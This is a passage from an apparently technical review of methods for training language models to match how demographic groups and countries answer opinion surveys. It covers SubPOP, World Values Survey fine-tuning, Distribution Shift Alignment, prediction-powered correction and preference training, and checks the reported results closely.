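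| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model's probability | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| Probability after one step | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.065 | 0.015 |

Each score moves in the opposite direction to its gradient, so A's score falls and the other three rise. The last row shows the result of subtracting the whole gradient from the scores in one step, which lowers the loss from 0.58 to about 0.33. Real training changes the weights that produce the scores, usually in much smaller steps, and averages the gradient over many examples. Suh and colleagues used 256 examples at a time. The gradient is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the group's shares.

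### Training on the top answer, or on repeated answers

A simpler method trains the model to give only the group's most common answer. The target becomes 100/0/0/0 and the gradient becomes −0.15, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. The update would push A's probability above 85 percent, although only 40 percent of the group chose A.

Suh and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B. The average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, only slightly better than the same model's 0.173 with persona prompting and no training. Training on the full shares reduced it to 0.106.

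Another method repeats each question with different answers, in proportion to their frequency. Ten copies of the example would have A as the answer four times, B three times, C twice and D once. Averaged over the ten copies, the gradient is the same as for the full shares. The results were also close to those for the full shares, with a distance of 0.110 for 50 copies of each question and 0.107 for 100.

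Suh and colleagues estimate that rounding shares to a whole number of copies introduces an error of about 0.01 for 50 copies and 0.005 for 100. Both errors are larger than the remaining differences they found, although they argue the opposite. The better argument for training on shares is efficiency, because one example replaces 50 or 100.

They also tried the Wasserstein distance as the loss. On held-out questions, training with it gave about the same Wasserstein distance as training with KL divergence, but a worse KL divergence. They kept KL divergence as the loss because it also works for answers that have no order.

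### SubPOP

The training set, SubPOP-Train, has 3,229 questions from 53 Pew surveys that OpinionQA does not use. Each question comes with the answer shares of 22 US groups defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion, for a total of about 70,000 examples. Suh and colleagues left out questions with more than ten possible answers and questions that depend on an earlier one. They also used GPT-4o to reword questions that made no sense outside the original questionnaire. They compared embeddings to find questions that OpinionQA also contains, and treated any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.87 as the same question.

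They trained four base models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. To save computing power, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed. For some of the model's weight matrices, LoRA trains two much smaller matrices and adds their product to the original. At the size they chose for the smaller matrices, adapting a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

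The table gives the average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA and on SubPOP-Eval, the questions from the General Social Survey. Persona prompting is the best of the three label formats. Modular Pluralism has one score per benchmark because it doesn't use these four models.

| Method | OpinionQA | SubPOP-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.285 | 0.279 |
| Persona prompting, Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.206 |
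| Persona prompting, Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.196 |
| Persona prompting, Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Persona prompting, Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama 2 13B | 0.102 | 0.113 |
| Fine-tuning, Mistral 7B | 0.096 | 0.115 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning was the best method for every model on both benchmarks, so the models didn't just learn patterns specific to Pew's questionnaires. Modular Pluralism was worse than a uniform guess at matching the distribution of answers, even though it misidentified the most common answer less often than persona prompting did (55.6 percent of the time on OpinionQA, compared with 72.7 percent).

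In both the preprint and the conference version, Suh and colleagues claim that fine-tuning reduced the distance on OpinionQA by 32 to 46 percent relative to the best alternative. Their table, which is the same in both versions, shows 32 to 40 percent. For the General Social Survey they claim 39 to 42 percent, which is correct relative to persona prompting. But Mistral did better with examples in its prompt than with a label alone, and the reduction relative to its score with examples was only 34 percent.

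The figure of 46 percent may come from a different calculation, the share of the gap closed:

gap closed = (d_prompt − d_tuned) / (d_prompt − d_noise)

Here d_noise is the distance for resampled respondents. On OpinionQA, Llama 2 7B's distance fell by 39 percent, which closed 47 percent of the gap between its original distance and d_noise. The second percentage is always higher because it excludes error from the survey itself.

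The comparison lacks two important baselines. Suh and colleagues didn't test asking a large post-trained model to state percentages, which other studies found to be the most accurate way to prompt. They also don't report how close the national answer shares come to each group's. The results therefore show that fine-tuning improves these four models, but not that it beats the best prompting.

### Differences between groups and topics

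Llama 2 7B improved for all 22 groups on OpinionQA, closing 38 to 54 percent of the gap. Suh and colleagues think the gains were this even because every group had the same number of training examples, whatever its share of the population.

The trained model still had a higher distance for small groups, at 0.159 for Muslims compared with 0.097 for white Americans. Much of this difference is probably survey noise, which is far larger for groups with few respondents.

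Results varied more by topic. For Llama 2 7B again, the distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053 on the survey about trust in science, but only from 0.191 to 0.145 on the survey about guns, a subject that no training survey focused on. The published results by topic for Llama 3 70B can't be right, because they are the same numbers as its results by group, in nearly the same order.

Twelve of the 14 surveys in OpinionQA predate every survey in the training set. OpinionQA therefore tests whether a model can fill in answers to other questions, not whether it can forecast how opinion will change.

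Starting from a post-trained model made little difference on OpinionQA but mattered on SubPOP-Eval, which comes from the new pollster. Before fine-tuning on survey data, the chat version of Llama 2 7B was much worse than a uniform guess, with a distance of 0.308 on OpinionQA and 0.383 on SubPOP-Eval. Fine-tuning reduced these distances to 0.109 and 0.148, compared with 0.106 and 0.121 for the fine-tuned base version. Fine-tuning on survey data can thus undo most of the overconfidence that post-training causes.

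### Groups the model never trained on

Researchers would most like predictions for groups they haven't surveyed. Suh and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 23 groups left out of the training data, including age groups, independents and Catholics. Training closed 43 percent of the gap on average, nearly as much as for the 22 groups in the training data. For people aged 18 to 29, the distance fell from 0.185 to 0.096, although the training data had no age groups. The model did worst on people whose race was recorded as "other" (27.5 percent of the gap closed) and on Orthodox Christians (29.8 percent).

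However, these groups weren't entirely new, because they overlap with the groups in the training data, as in the tests of GPO. The model may also have learned patterns that help with any group, such as how widely answers usually spread or how rarely people choose "refused".

Suh and colleagues tested whether the model uses the group label by comparing its predictions for one group with the real answers of another. If it does, its predictions for people with postgraduate degrees should be closest to what those people answered, somewhat further from the answers of college graduates and furthest from those of people who didn't finish high school. Llama 2 7B didn't show this pattern before fine-tuning but did afterwards, even though the fine-tuning data covered only two levels of education. The predictions also followed the human pattern for age, party and ideology, but not for people in the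 "other" racial category, which Suh and colleagues suspect is too mixed to predict.

The test is good evidence that the trained model uses the label, but it doesn't measure how much of the improvement depends on it. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski et al. (2025) trained models to predict how people would annotate texts in five tasks, using information about their demographic traits. The predictions improved, but mostly because the models learned the habits of individual annotators. A model can't learn individual habits from SubPOP, which has only group shares, but the result shows that better predictions needn't mean a model has learned how groups differ.

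### How much more data would help

Suh and colleagues also trained three of the models on parts of the data. A random quarter of it produced 72 to 78 percent of the full improvement. For Mistral 7B, the curve that best fits the results is:

distance = 0.157 × x^(−0.103)

where x is the amount of data as a percentage of SubPOP-Train. Each doubling of the data therefore cuts the distance by about 7 percent. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring it down to 0.07.

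This estimate extrapolates far beyond the tested range, which ran only from a quarter of the data to all of it. The curve also has to flatten eventually, since no amount of training removes the noise in the surveys. Even if the estimate is right, it would require about 81,000 questions, 25 times the current data. Pew runs about 20 of these surveys a year, so collecting that many questions would take more than 60 years at the average number per survey in SubPOP's 53 surveys. Researchers could add other pollsters' surveys or more groups per question instead, but the curve doesn't show how much either would help.

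### Training on countries

Cao and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as trust, religion and politics in dozens of countries. They asked the model how someone from a given country would answer a question. As in SubPOP, they compared the probabilities of the answer letters with the real answer shares using forward KL divergence, and trained with LoRA.

They trained seven models on 46 countries and 150 questions. They then tested the models on eight African countries, on 11 countries with medium GDP, and on about 60 questions about politics that were not in the training data. Their score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better. In a control test, they replaced the country in the prompt with another one chosen at random. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

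| Test | Before training | After training, random country | After training, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Medium-GDP countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |
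| Average | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |

Training helped on every test, but naming the right country accounted for only a small part of the gain. With a random country in the prompt, the trained model kept 82 percent of its average improvement. Across the seven models, this share ranged from about half to nine-tenths. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning how people in general answer such questions and how much they disagree.

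Cao and colleagues report that using a random country in the control test lowered the trained models' scores by 16.7 percent on average, and they conclude that training made the models more sensitive to the country. Their table shows drops of only 2 to 5 percent for each model. These are still larger than the drops before training, so they are right that sensitivity increased, but they exaggerate by how much.

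New questions were harder than new countries, as expected, because a model tested on a familiar question has already been trained on 46 other countries' answers to it. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, training raised the score on new questions in familiar countries only from 0.749 to 0.770. Suh and colleagues found larger gains on new questions, perhaps because they trained on more than 20 times as many questions. Researchers who can ask a few people the new question can also train on their answers, a case that *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) treats separately.

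Cao and colleagues report the baseline missing from the GPO study, which is the average of the other groups' answers to the same question. It scored only 0.509 for the African countries. That number is hard to believe, because the trained model scored 0.826 when the prompt named a random country, and those predictions should have been no better than a typical country's answers. Without a reliable baseline, it's unclear how much the language model improves on simple averaging.

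The models transferred to a different survey. On questions from Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, Llama 3 8B Instruct improved from 0.617 to 0.767 for one set of countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 for another. Results in Chinese were close to those in English, with an average of 0.816 for the same model.

### Remaining errors

All the models' predictions were too similar across countries, both before and after training. Training made the predictions of the base version of Llama 3 vary slightly more between countries, but made those of the post-trained version vary less. Too little variation is a serious fault for anyone who wants to compare countries, and it doesn't show up in an average score.

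Part of what the models learned also depended on the order of the answers. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the options, the score for African countries on familiar questions fell from 0.881 to 0.820, about a quarter of the gain from training. They consider the effect small, which is true for new questions, where the drop was about an eighth of the gain.

The choice of loss seemed to matter more in this study than in SubPOP. For African countries on familiar questions, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.881 with KL divergence, 0.809 with cross-entropy and 0.774 with Wasserstein distance. The cross-entropy result is odd, because cross-entropy and KL divergence should produce the same updates when both use the same answer shares as the target. Cao and colleagues may have used a different target for cross-entropy, such as the most common answer alone.

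The method also works better on some models than on others. Cao and colleagues had trouble getting the original Qwen 7B to learn the task, and suggest that its earlier safety training interfered. A similar problem might explain why Wu and colleagues got poor results when they applied this method to Qwen2.5 7B in their comparison with Demographic Pluralism.

### Evidence from 2026

Later studies of survey training on newer models, mostly in different settings, have had less encouraging results. *Population Fidelity* (2026) applied both kinds of training to Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, and tested it on demographic groups in five World Values Survey countries. Its score covers both the accuracy of the groups' answer shares and the differences between groups. Training on SubPOP lowered this score in six of eight tests. The two improvements were on religious attendance, the test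 question most similar to those in SubPOP.

This was a hard test for SubPOP, because its data covers only Americans and most of the test groups lived elsewhere. The paper treats the result as a test of transfer, not a replication. But Cao and colleagues, who trained on the World Values Survey, had a similar problem on a question about happiness. The accuracy of the answer shares barely changed, from 0.892 to 0.894, while the overall score fell from 0.488 to 0.437 because the model's predictions for different groups became more alike.

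*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) trained Tulu 3 70B and Qwen 3.5 9B on the World Values Survey and measured the spread of their answers within each country. The standard deviation was 0.50 times the human value for Tulu and 0.62 times for Qwen. In these tests the models always gave their most probable answer, which hides disagreement even if the underlying probabilities are perfect. The results are therefore only weak evidence against the training, but they are a reason for researchers not to rely on a trained model's most probable answer alone.

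*Beyond Marginal Distributions* found a similar problem in OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned to represent different groups. OpinionGPT matched answer shares better than persona prompting for all but two groups. But for political groups, both methods produced less variety than the real respondents did.

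## Fine-tuning when only a small or skewed sample is available

Suppose a researcher has surveyed about 900 people and wants to know what older people in rural areas think. Only ten respondents are in that group, too few to give a reliable estimate. Fine-tuning a model on all 900 people's answers might help, but ordinary fine-tuning moves the model's probabilities towards the answer shares in the training data, including any chance errors. If the training succeeds completely, the model just reproduces the survey figures the researcher already had.

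This objection matters a great deal when the survey and the model cover the same question, but less for a dataset such as SubPOP, because a model trained on it answers questions that weren't in the training surveys.

### The raw-sample baseline

To test the objection, researchers can draw a small sample from a large survey, fine-tune a model on the sample, and compare both the model and the sample with the full survey. Fine-tuning has helped only if the model matches the full survey more closely than the sample does.

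Huang, Li and Shao made this comparison in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They chose 20 questions from each of five surveys: two rounds of the European Social Survey, the World Values Survey and two Chinese surveys. They trained models on the answers of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents and treated the complete survey as the truth. Each group shared five or six traits, such as age, gender and political leaning, so some groups were very small. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance in steps along the answer scale:

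| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training sample | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Prompting without training | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

Ordinary fine-tuning here means training on the observed answer shares, as Suh and colleagues did. Its error was only about a tenth lower than the raw sample's with the Qwen models, and slightly higher with Llama. Depending on the survey, it improved on the raw sample for 48 to 63 percent of groups. A researcher without the larger survey could not tell which groups those were.

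Prompting did far worse than using the sample directly. The researchers took the prompted model's answer shares from token probabilities, so asking it for percentages instead might have narrowed the gap.

### Distribution Shift Alignment

The last row of the table shows the method that Huang and colleagues propose. It relies on the idea that a model may not accurately estimate how many people like sports cars, but may still correctly predict that young people like them more than middle-aged people do.

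The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on the observed shares. The second stage has four steps:

1. Find pairs of groups that differ in exactly one trait, such as older urban and older rural people. Keep the pairs in which both groups have at least ten respondents.
2. Estimate how answers shift when that trait changes. This estimate pools the first-stage predictions for all pairs with the same change, so the urban–rural shift draws on every age group.
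3. Apply the shift to the prediction for one group in a pair, which gives a target for the other.
4. Train the model towards the target, but adjust it only through its prediction for the smaller group, whose observed shares are less reliable.

For example, suppose the survey asked whether the government should spend more on buses, and these shares agreed:

| Age | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% of 200 people | 40% of 150 people |
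| 40 to 59 | 55% of 200 people | 35% of 150 people |
| 60 and over | 50% of 180 people | 50% of 10 people |

In the two younger groups, rural people are 20 points less likely to agree. Older rural people seem to be an exception, but the margin of error for ten people is about 31 points. The paper gives a formula for transferring the shift from one age group to another:

P(answer | older, rural) ∝ P(answer | older, urban) × P(answer | younger, rural) / P(answer | younger, urban)

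Using the under-40s, this gives 0.50 × 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.33 for "agree" and 0.50 × 0.60 / 0.40 = 0.75 for "disagree". Rescaled to add up to 100 percent, these become 31 and 69 percent. The 40-to-59 group also gives 31 percent for "agree". The second stage would therefore move the model's prediction for older rural people from about 50 percent towards 31 percent.

The algorithm instead represents shifts with quantile mapping, which suits answers on an ordered scale. It sorts each group's answers from lowest to highest and compares the two groups at each decile. If rural answers are one point lower throughout, it subtracts one point from older urban people's answers to get the target. The result is usually similar to the formula's but not identical, so the paper's proof that the formula is exact doesn't strictly apply to the algorithm. The proof also assumes that the researcher knows the other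 groups' true shares, but a survey provides only estimates.

### How much it helps, and when it fails

With Qwen3 4B, Distribution Shift Alignment had an average distance of 0.106, about a fifth below the raw sample's, and it improved on the raw sample for 94 to 99 percent of groups. The advantage nearly disappeared when the training sample was large, because the raw shares were already accurate.

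Huang and colleagues claim that the method can save 53 to 69 percent of the survey data without losing accuracy, but the averages in the table suggest a saving of about 38 percent. Sampling error usually falls with the square root of the number of respondents, so reducing the distance from 0.135 to 0.106 without the method would take about 1.6 times as many respondents. The published figure comes from a separate comparison across sample sizes, which may explain the difference, but a researcher planning a survey shouldn't count on halving its cost.

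The researchers also tested the method on questions and countries outside the training data, using Cao and colleagues' split of the World Values Survey. With Qwen3 4B, the method reduced the distance relative to ordinary fine-tuning by 21 percent for new questions, 12 percent for new countries and 8 percent when both were new. They think the benefit shrinks because shifts learned in one population may not hold in another.

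The method assumes that each trait changes people's answers in the same way whatever their other traits are. Huang and colleagues call this independence between background variables, but the traits themselves can be correlated, as when rural people are older on average. The assumption fails when the effect of one trait depends on another. For example, younger rural people may see little use for buses because they drive, while older rural people may depend on them because they can no longer drive. If 70 percent of older rural people wanted more buses, the method would replace a poor estimate of 50 percent with a worse one of 31 percent.

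Such cases were probably uncommon in these surveys, since a high share of groups improved. But they are hardest to detect in very small groups, where the method has the most influence.

Huang and colleagues' comparison leaves out multinomial logistic regression, a standard statistical model that predicts answers from traits. This model can make the same assumption about separate effects and would also pool the urban–rural difference across age groups, without a language model. Its results aren't reported, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the language model's knowledge and how much from pooling.

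### Training on people who are easy to reach

*Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuned language models with conventional classifiers, including logistic regression. It also studies convenience samples, which pose a harder problem than small random samples. A convenience sample consists of people who are easy or cheap to recruit, such as students, and its raw shares can be wrong no matter how many people it includes. A language model might compensate with what it learned about other people before fine-tuning.

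The researchers predicted the votes of a random fifth of participants in a survey about Germany's 2017 election. There were eight possible answers, including not voting. For training, they used either all the remaining participants or only those who were students (6 percent of participants), lived in the eastern state of Thuringia (5 percent), or were unemployed (2 percent). Each training example paired a person's profile with their vote.

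Fine-tuning helped most with the student sample. Fine-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters came much closer to the true vote shares than any of the classifiers or GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The best classifier, logistic regression, had a total variation distance of 0.295 from the true shares. Giving more weight to students who resembled the wider population reduced this only to 0.282.

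With the Thuringian sample, the fine-tuned models and the classifiers matched the vote shares about equally well. Both predicted too many votes for the Christian Democrats and too few for the Greens, which reflected how Thuringians had voted. According to the paper's summary, fine-tuning matched vote shares better for both samples, but the detailed results support this only for students. Fine-tuning didn't help with the unemployed sample. The models reproduced the sample's high share of non-voters, and GPT-4o did slightly better without training.

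The unemployed sample was the smallest and the most skewed, so its size or its skew could explain the failure. A test with random samples suggests that size mattered. Untrained models were competitive only when the training sample was below 5 percent of the survey. Fine-tuned models clearly beat the classifiers with samples of about 5 to 40 percent, and the classifiers caught up at 80 percent.

The profiles included the party a person identified with, as they did in the GPT-3 voting study by Argyle and colleagues, and this made votes unusually easy to predict. When Holtdirk and colleagues removed this trait, the model trained on students predicted too many non-voters and votes for left-leaning parties, as expected from a student sample. This harder test is a better guide to how the method would work on other questions, but it covers only one election, and the researchers took their "convenience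 samples" from a carefully run survey. Students who actually volunteer may differ from other students in ways that no profile records.

### Totals, relations and individuals

A model can get the totals right and still be wrong about who gives which answer. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested separately whether a model reproduces the spread of answers across the population, the relations between answers and people's traits, and the answers of particular individuals.

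Choi and colleagues used data from a South Korean survey of 1,466 people in May 2020. Respondents rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them true and half false. The researchers treated 74 respondents as a pilot sample, the small first round that often precedes a full survey, and tested the models on the other 1,392. They calculated a discernment score for each person by subtracting the average rating of the false claims from that of the true ones, so people who could tell the two apart scored higher.

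They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B in two ways. One version wrote its answers as text, and the other had a small classification network that chose among the survey's answers. The table compares them with prompting:

| Method | Distance between score distributions | Agreement on relations with 12 traits | Correlation for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, all claims together | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
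| Prompting, one claim at a time | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Prompting with five pilot respondents, all claims together | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuning, written answers | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning, classification network | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

Lower is better in the first column, and 1 is perfect in the other two. *Beyond the Mean* states in its conference abstract that fine-tuning with a classification network was best on nearly every measure, but that method's lead is clear only for the score distribution. On the other two measures, its margins of error overlap with those for prompting one claim at a time. The two fine-tuned versions used training data from the same 74 people but produced very different results, so fine-tuning alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. Each result comes from one pilot sample and one training run.

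The best correlation for individuals, 0.37, accounts for only about 14 percent of the differences between people's scores, which is too little for simulated people to stand in for particular respondents.

The best model also did worse within political groups. Agreement on relations fell from 0.85 overall to 0.40 among conservatives, although the uncertainty range for the conservative figure is 0 to 0.65. If the pilot was typical, it included only about 11 conservatives. The distance between score distributions was 0.27 for conservatives, 0.22 for independents and 0.31 for liberals, but only 0.17 for everyone together, apparently because errors in different groups cancelled out.

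### Correcting a frozen model

Instead of training a model on a small sample, a researcher can leave the model unchanged and use the sample to correct its predictions. The best-known way to do this is prediction-powered inference. It needs survey answers from a representative sample of the group, and a much larger file, such as census data, that lists the traits of many members but not their opinions. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both. For the share that gives a particular answer, the corrected estimate is:

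p = m_large + (p_sample − m_sample)

Here m_large is the share the model predicts in the large file, m_sample is the share it predicts among the people surveyed, and p_sample is the share of those people who gave the answer. Suppose the model predicts that 70 percent of Democrats in the large file would say the country is losing ground in science. For the 100 Democrats in the survey, it predicts 72 percent, but only 64 percent said so. The model's prediction for the survey was 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for Democrats in the large file is 70 − 8 = 62 percent.

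If the model overestimates by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels out, so the estimate is right on average even with a biased model. But the bias has to be measured on people whose answers the model hasn't learned. Choi and colleagues explain why the same pilot data can't be used both to fine-tune the model and to correct its estimate. If the model has memorised the pilot answers, m_sample equals p_sample, so the correction is zero and errors about everyone else remain.

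The benefit over using the survey alone is greater precision. According to Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, when the large file is big enough and the predictions are well scaled, n respondents provide as much precision as this many would without a model:

n_effective ≈ n / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's predictions explain. If it is 0.10, 100 respondents provide about as much information as 111 would without the model. Wei and Zhu tested this on 37 opinion questions and 46 health questions from large US surveys, using census data on more than three million people as the large file. Conventional models trained on earlier surveys had the same effect as adding 7.5 percent more respondents for opinion questions and 12.2 percent more for health questions. For the best language models, the equivalent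 increase was less than 3 percent for either type of question.

Language models may be more useful for new questions, which no earlier survey can help to predict. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rate their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, about the same as a conventional model trained on nearly 1,000 people's answers. The conventional model reached 0.49 when trained on 5,000 answers.

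### How to divide the human answers

Fine-tuning and correction can work together if they use different respondents. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested combinations of the two on a US diet survey and two Pew questions. Without correction, four ways of prompting or fine-tuning models produced averages that were off by 35 to 86 percent. The abstract gives the range as 24 to 86 percent, but the 24 percent is the error of a baseline that used random answers or the previous day's diet. This baseline was more accurate on average than any of the language models.

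With 100 human answers for correction, the average errors fell to between 3 and 5 percent. The researchers used a version of the formula that multiplies both model predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to reduce the estimate's uncertainty. The weight averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the human answers. As a result, precision usually improved by less than 7 percent, and by 14 percent at most.

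Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers from the diet survey between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more answers for fine-tuning raised precision slightly but increased the error. They warn that the best division may differ for other surveys.

Correction can make an estimate worse. In the Korean study, prompting with examples, one claim at a time, produced average ratings of 2.02 for false claims and 3.13 for true ones, close to the survey's 2.04 and 3.13. Correction moved these estimates to 2.11 and 3.07. The corrected averages from all four prompting methods were close to these values, which suggests that they mainly reflected the 74 pilot respondents. If so, the pilot alone would have been closer to the survey than the best fine-tuned model was on true claims (where the model averaged 3.23), but not on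 false ones (2.01).

### Learning a correction from other questions

Prediction-powered inference needs human answers to the same question. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, train a network to correct GPT-4o's answers to questions that no human has been asked. The network takes an embedding of the question and 50 GPT-4o answers, each given as a different person, and predicts the average human answer. Using the 50 separate answers can help because they show how much the simulated people disagree, which their average would not show.

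The researchers trained the network on 80 percent of 385 OpinionQA questions and tested it on the rest. Its average error was 0.31 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.62 points for GPT-4o's uncorrected average. A network given only the question, without GPT-4o's answers, had an error of 0.47 points, so about half the improvement came from learning how people had answered other questions. Giving the network only the average of GPT-4o's 50 answers, instead of all 50, produced an error of 0.36 points.

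This method predicts only an average, not an opinion distribution. It also lacks the check against surveyed people's answers that keeps prediction-powered inference right on average. If a new question is unlike the training questions, the network may correct the model in the wrong direction.

### When correction is safer

Prediction-powered inference is the safer choice when a researcher needs a defensible estimate for a question and has a random sample of the group. It provides a margin of error, and with a suitable weight, a poor model does little harm beyond the wasted effort of running it. Fine-tuning has neither safeguard, and without a larger survey the researcher can't tell whether it has made the estimated shares for a group more or less accurate.

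The advantage depends on the sample. Wei and Zhu stress that the method doesn't correct for people the survey didn't reach or who refused to answer. With a student sample, it would correct the model towards students' opinions. In the German study, fine-tuning did better than that, but it also copied much of the skew in the study's other samples.

Very small groups are also a problem, because ten people are too few to measure a model's error reliably. Using one correction for the whole population instead can increase the error for some groups. When Krsteski and colleagues did this in the diet survey, the error fell for six of seven groups but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women. For very small groups, pooling shifts across other groups may be better, if the researcher has reason to believe that the traits act separately.

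Correction also changes only the estimate, so the model's simulated answers remain as biased as before. A researcher who wants to ask simulated respondents follow-up questions still needs to improve the model itself. For that purpose, Krsteski and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on all the available human answers.

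## Training free-text answers to follow a distribution

Survey fine-tuning adjusts the probabilities of a few option letters, but chatbots usually answer users in sentences. A model that perfectly matches a group's distribution on the Pew question may still produce a different distribution of opinions in its written replies when someone asks how American science is doing without listing options.

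Written replies are harder to train because they contain many tokens and because people can put one view in many ways. The model's share for a view s is the total probability of all the replies that express it:

P(s | x) = Σ_{y expressing s} Π_t p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

A single view, such as that the country is losing ground, can be worded in too many ways to list, so researchers have a judge model sort sampled replies by view. The judge's mistakes can carry over into training. Suppose the target is 80/20 on a two-sided question, and the judge misclassifies 10 percent of the replies on each side. A model trained until the judge counts 80 percent on the larger side would express that view 87.5 percent of the time, and the minority view too rarely. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that varied replies can reflect unsupported uncertainty rather than real disagreement, so variety doesn't prove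 a good match.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives evidence that a model can favour one side when choosing between answers and the other when writing its own. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 to choose between two written answers to everyday questions, always favouring the same side of a cultural value such as individualism. This also moved its written replies towards the trained side, from a balanced 4 to about 6.1 on a seven-point scale. When the researchers told the model to take the opposite side, it still chose the trained side's option on almost every question, but its written replies leaned slightly towards the side requested (4.89).

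By contrast, in Nelson Jo's *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, training a small model on option letters did not visibly change the replies it wrote. A change in its opinions could easily have gone unnoticed, because Jo trained it towards a spread of answers rather than one side, and only two of the eight test questions were about politics.

### Models trained on a community's own texts

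Training a model on what a group's members write or read is one way to get prose that reflects the group. CommunityLM used a community's own texts, and a 2023 study by Chu and colleagues used media diets, meaning the news a group consumes.

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) connects several such community models to a larger general-purpose model. Only the community models need training, so the large model can be a commercial one with private weights. The paper mainly uses communities defined by perspective or culture, and others can add their own. Each request also has to run through the community models, which Feng and colleagues consider little extra computation when the main model is many times larger.

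*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes three ways of combining the models. To present a range of views, the large model summarises the community models' replies. To adopt one perspective, it selects the most suitable community model and bases its answer on that model's reply. To match a population, the system combines the models' token probabilities:

P(y | x) = Σ_k w_k P_k(y | x)

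Here P_k is community model k's probability for the token y, and w_k is the community's weight. According to Jo, the weights describe each community's share of the population, such as the shares of Democrats and Republicans. Jo objects that this approach assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. People who post online or appear in a collection of news stories may differ from their group as a whole, and correct weights don't remove that difference.

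This design can identify a group's most common answer but still get the distribution wrong, as Modular Pluralism did in the SubPOP comparison. Suppose a group splits 40/30/20/10 over answers A to D, and three community models with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 each put all their probability on one answer. If the first two put it on A and the third on B, the weighted average is 80/20/0/0. The top answer is correct, but the total variation distance from the group's distribution is 0.4, twice that of a uniform guess. Averaging preserves disagreement between communities, but it can't recover disagreement within a community that the community's model has lost. Selecting only one community model also removes the disagreement between communities.

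### Why preference training favours the majority

Developers usually shape a chatbot's prose through training on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method that uses pairs of replies, a and b, where a person preferred a. For each pair, it calculates a margin:

m = λ [ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − ln(π(b)/π_ref(b))]

π is the model's probability for a reply, π_ref is its probability before DPO, and λ sets how close the model must stay to its starting point. The loss is −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so it falls as reply a becomes more likely relative to reply b.

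If 60 percent of people prefer a and 40 percent prefer b, the average loss is lowest at m = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With λ = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a over b by e^(m/λ), or about 58. A model that started at 50/50 would end near 98/2, even though people split 60/40.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) saw this pattern in *No Preference Left Behind* when they trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B on conflicting preferences. The margin grew for replies expressing the most common view, but for the least common view it was negative and kept falling. They attribute this to opposing pairs partly cancelling each other out.

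Training on a learned reward has the same tendency. Dierking and colleagues use β for the strength of this training, which is higher when the model may move further from its starting point. If every reply on one side of a question earns a reward higher by Δ, training multiplies that side's odds by e^(βΔ). With β = 50 and Δ = 0.1, a model that began at 50/50 ends above 99 percent for that side. They call this default collapse because it affects the answers a model gives when the prompt doesn't ask for a perspective.

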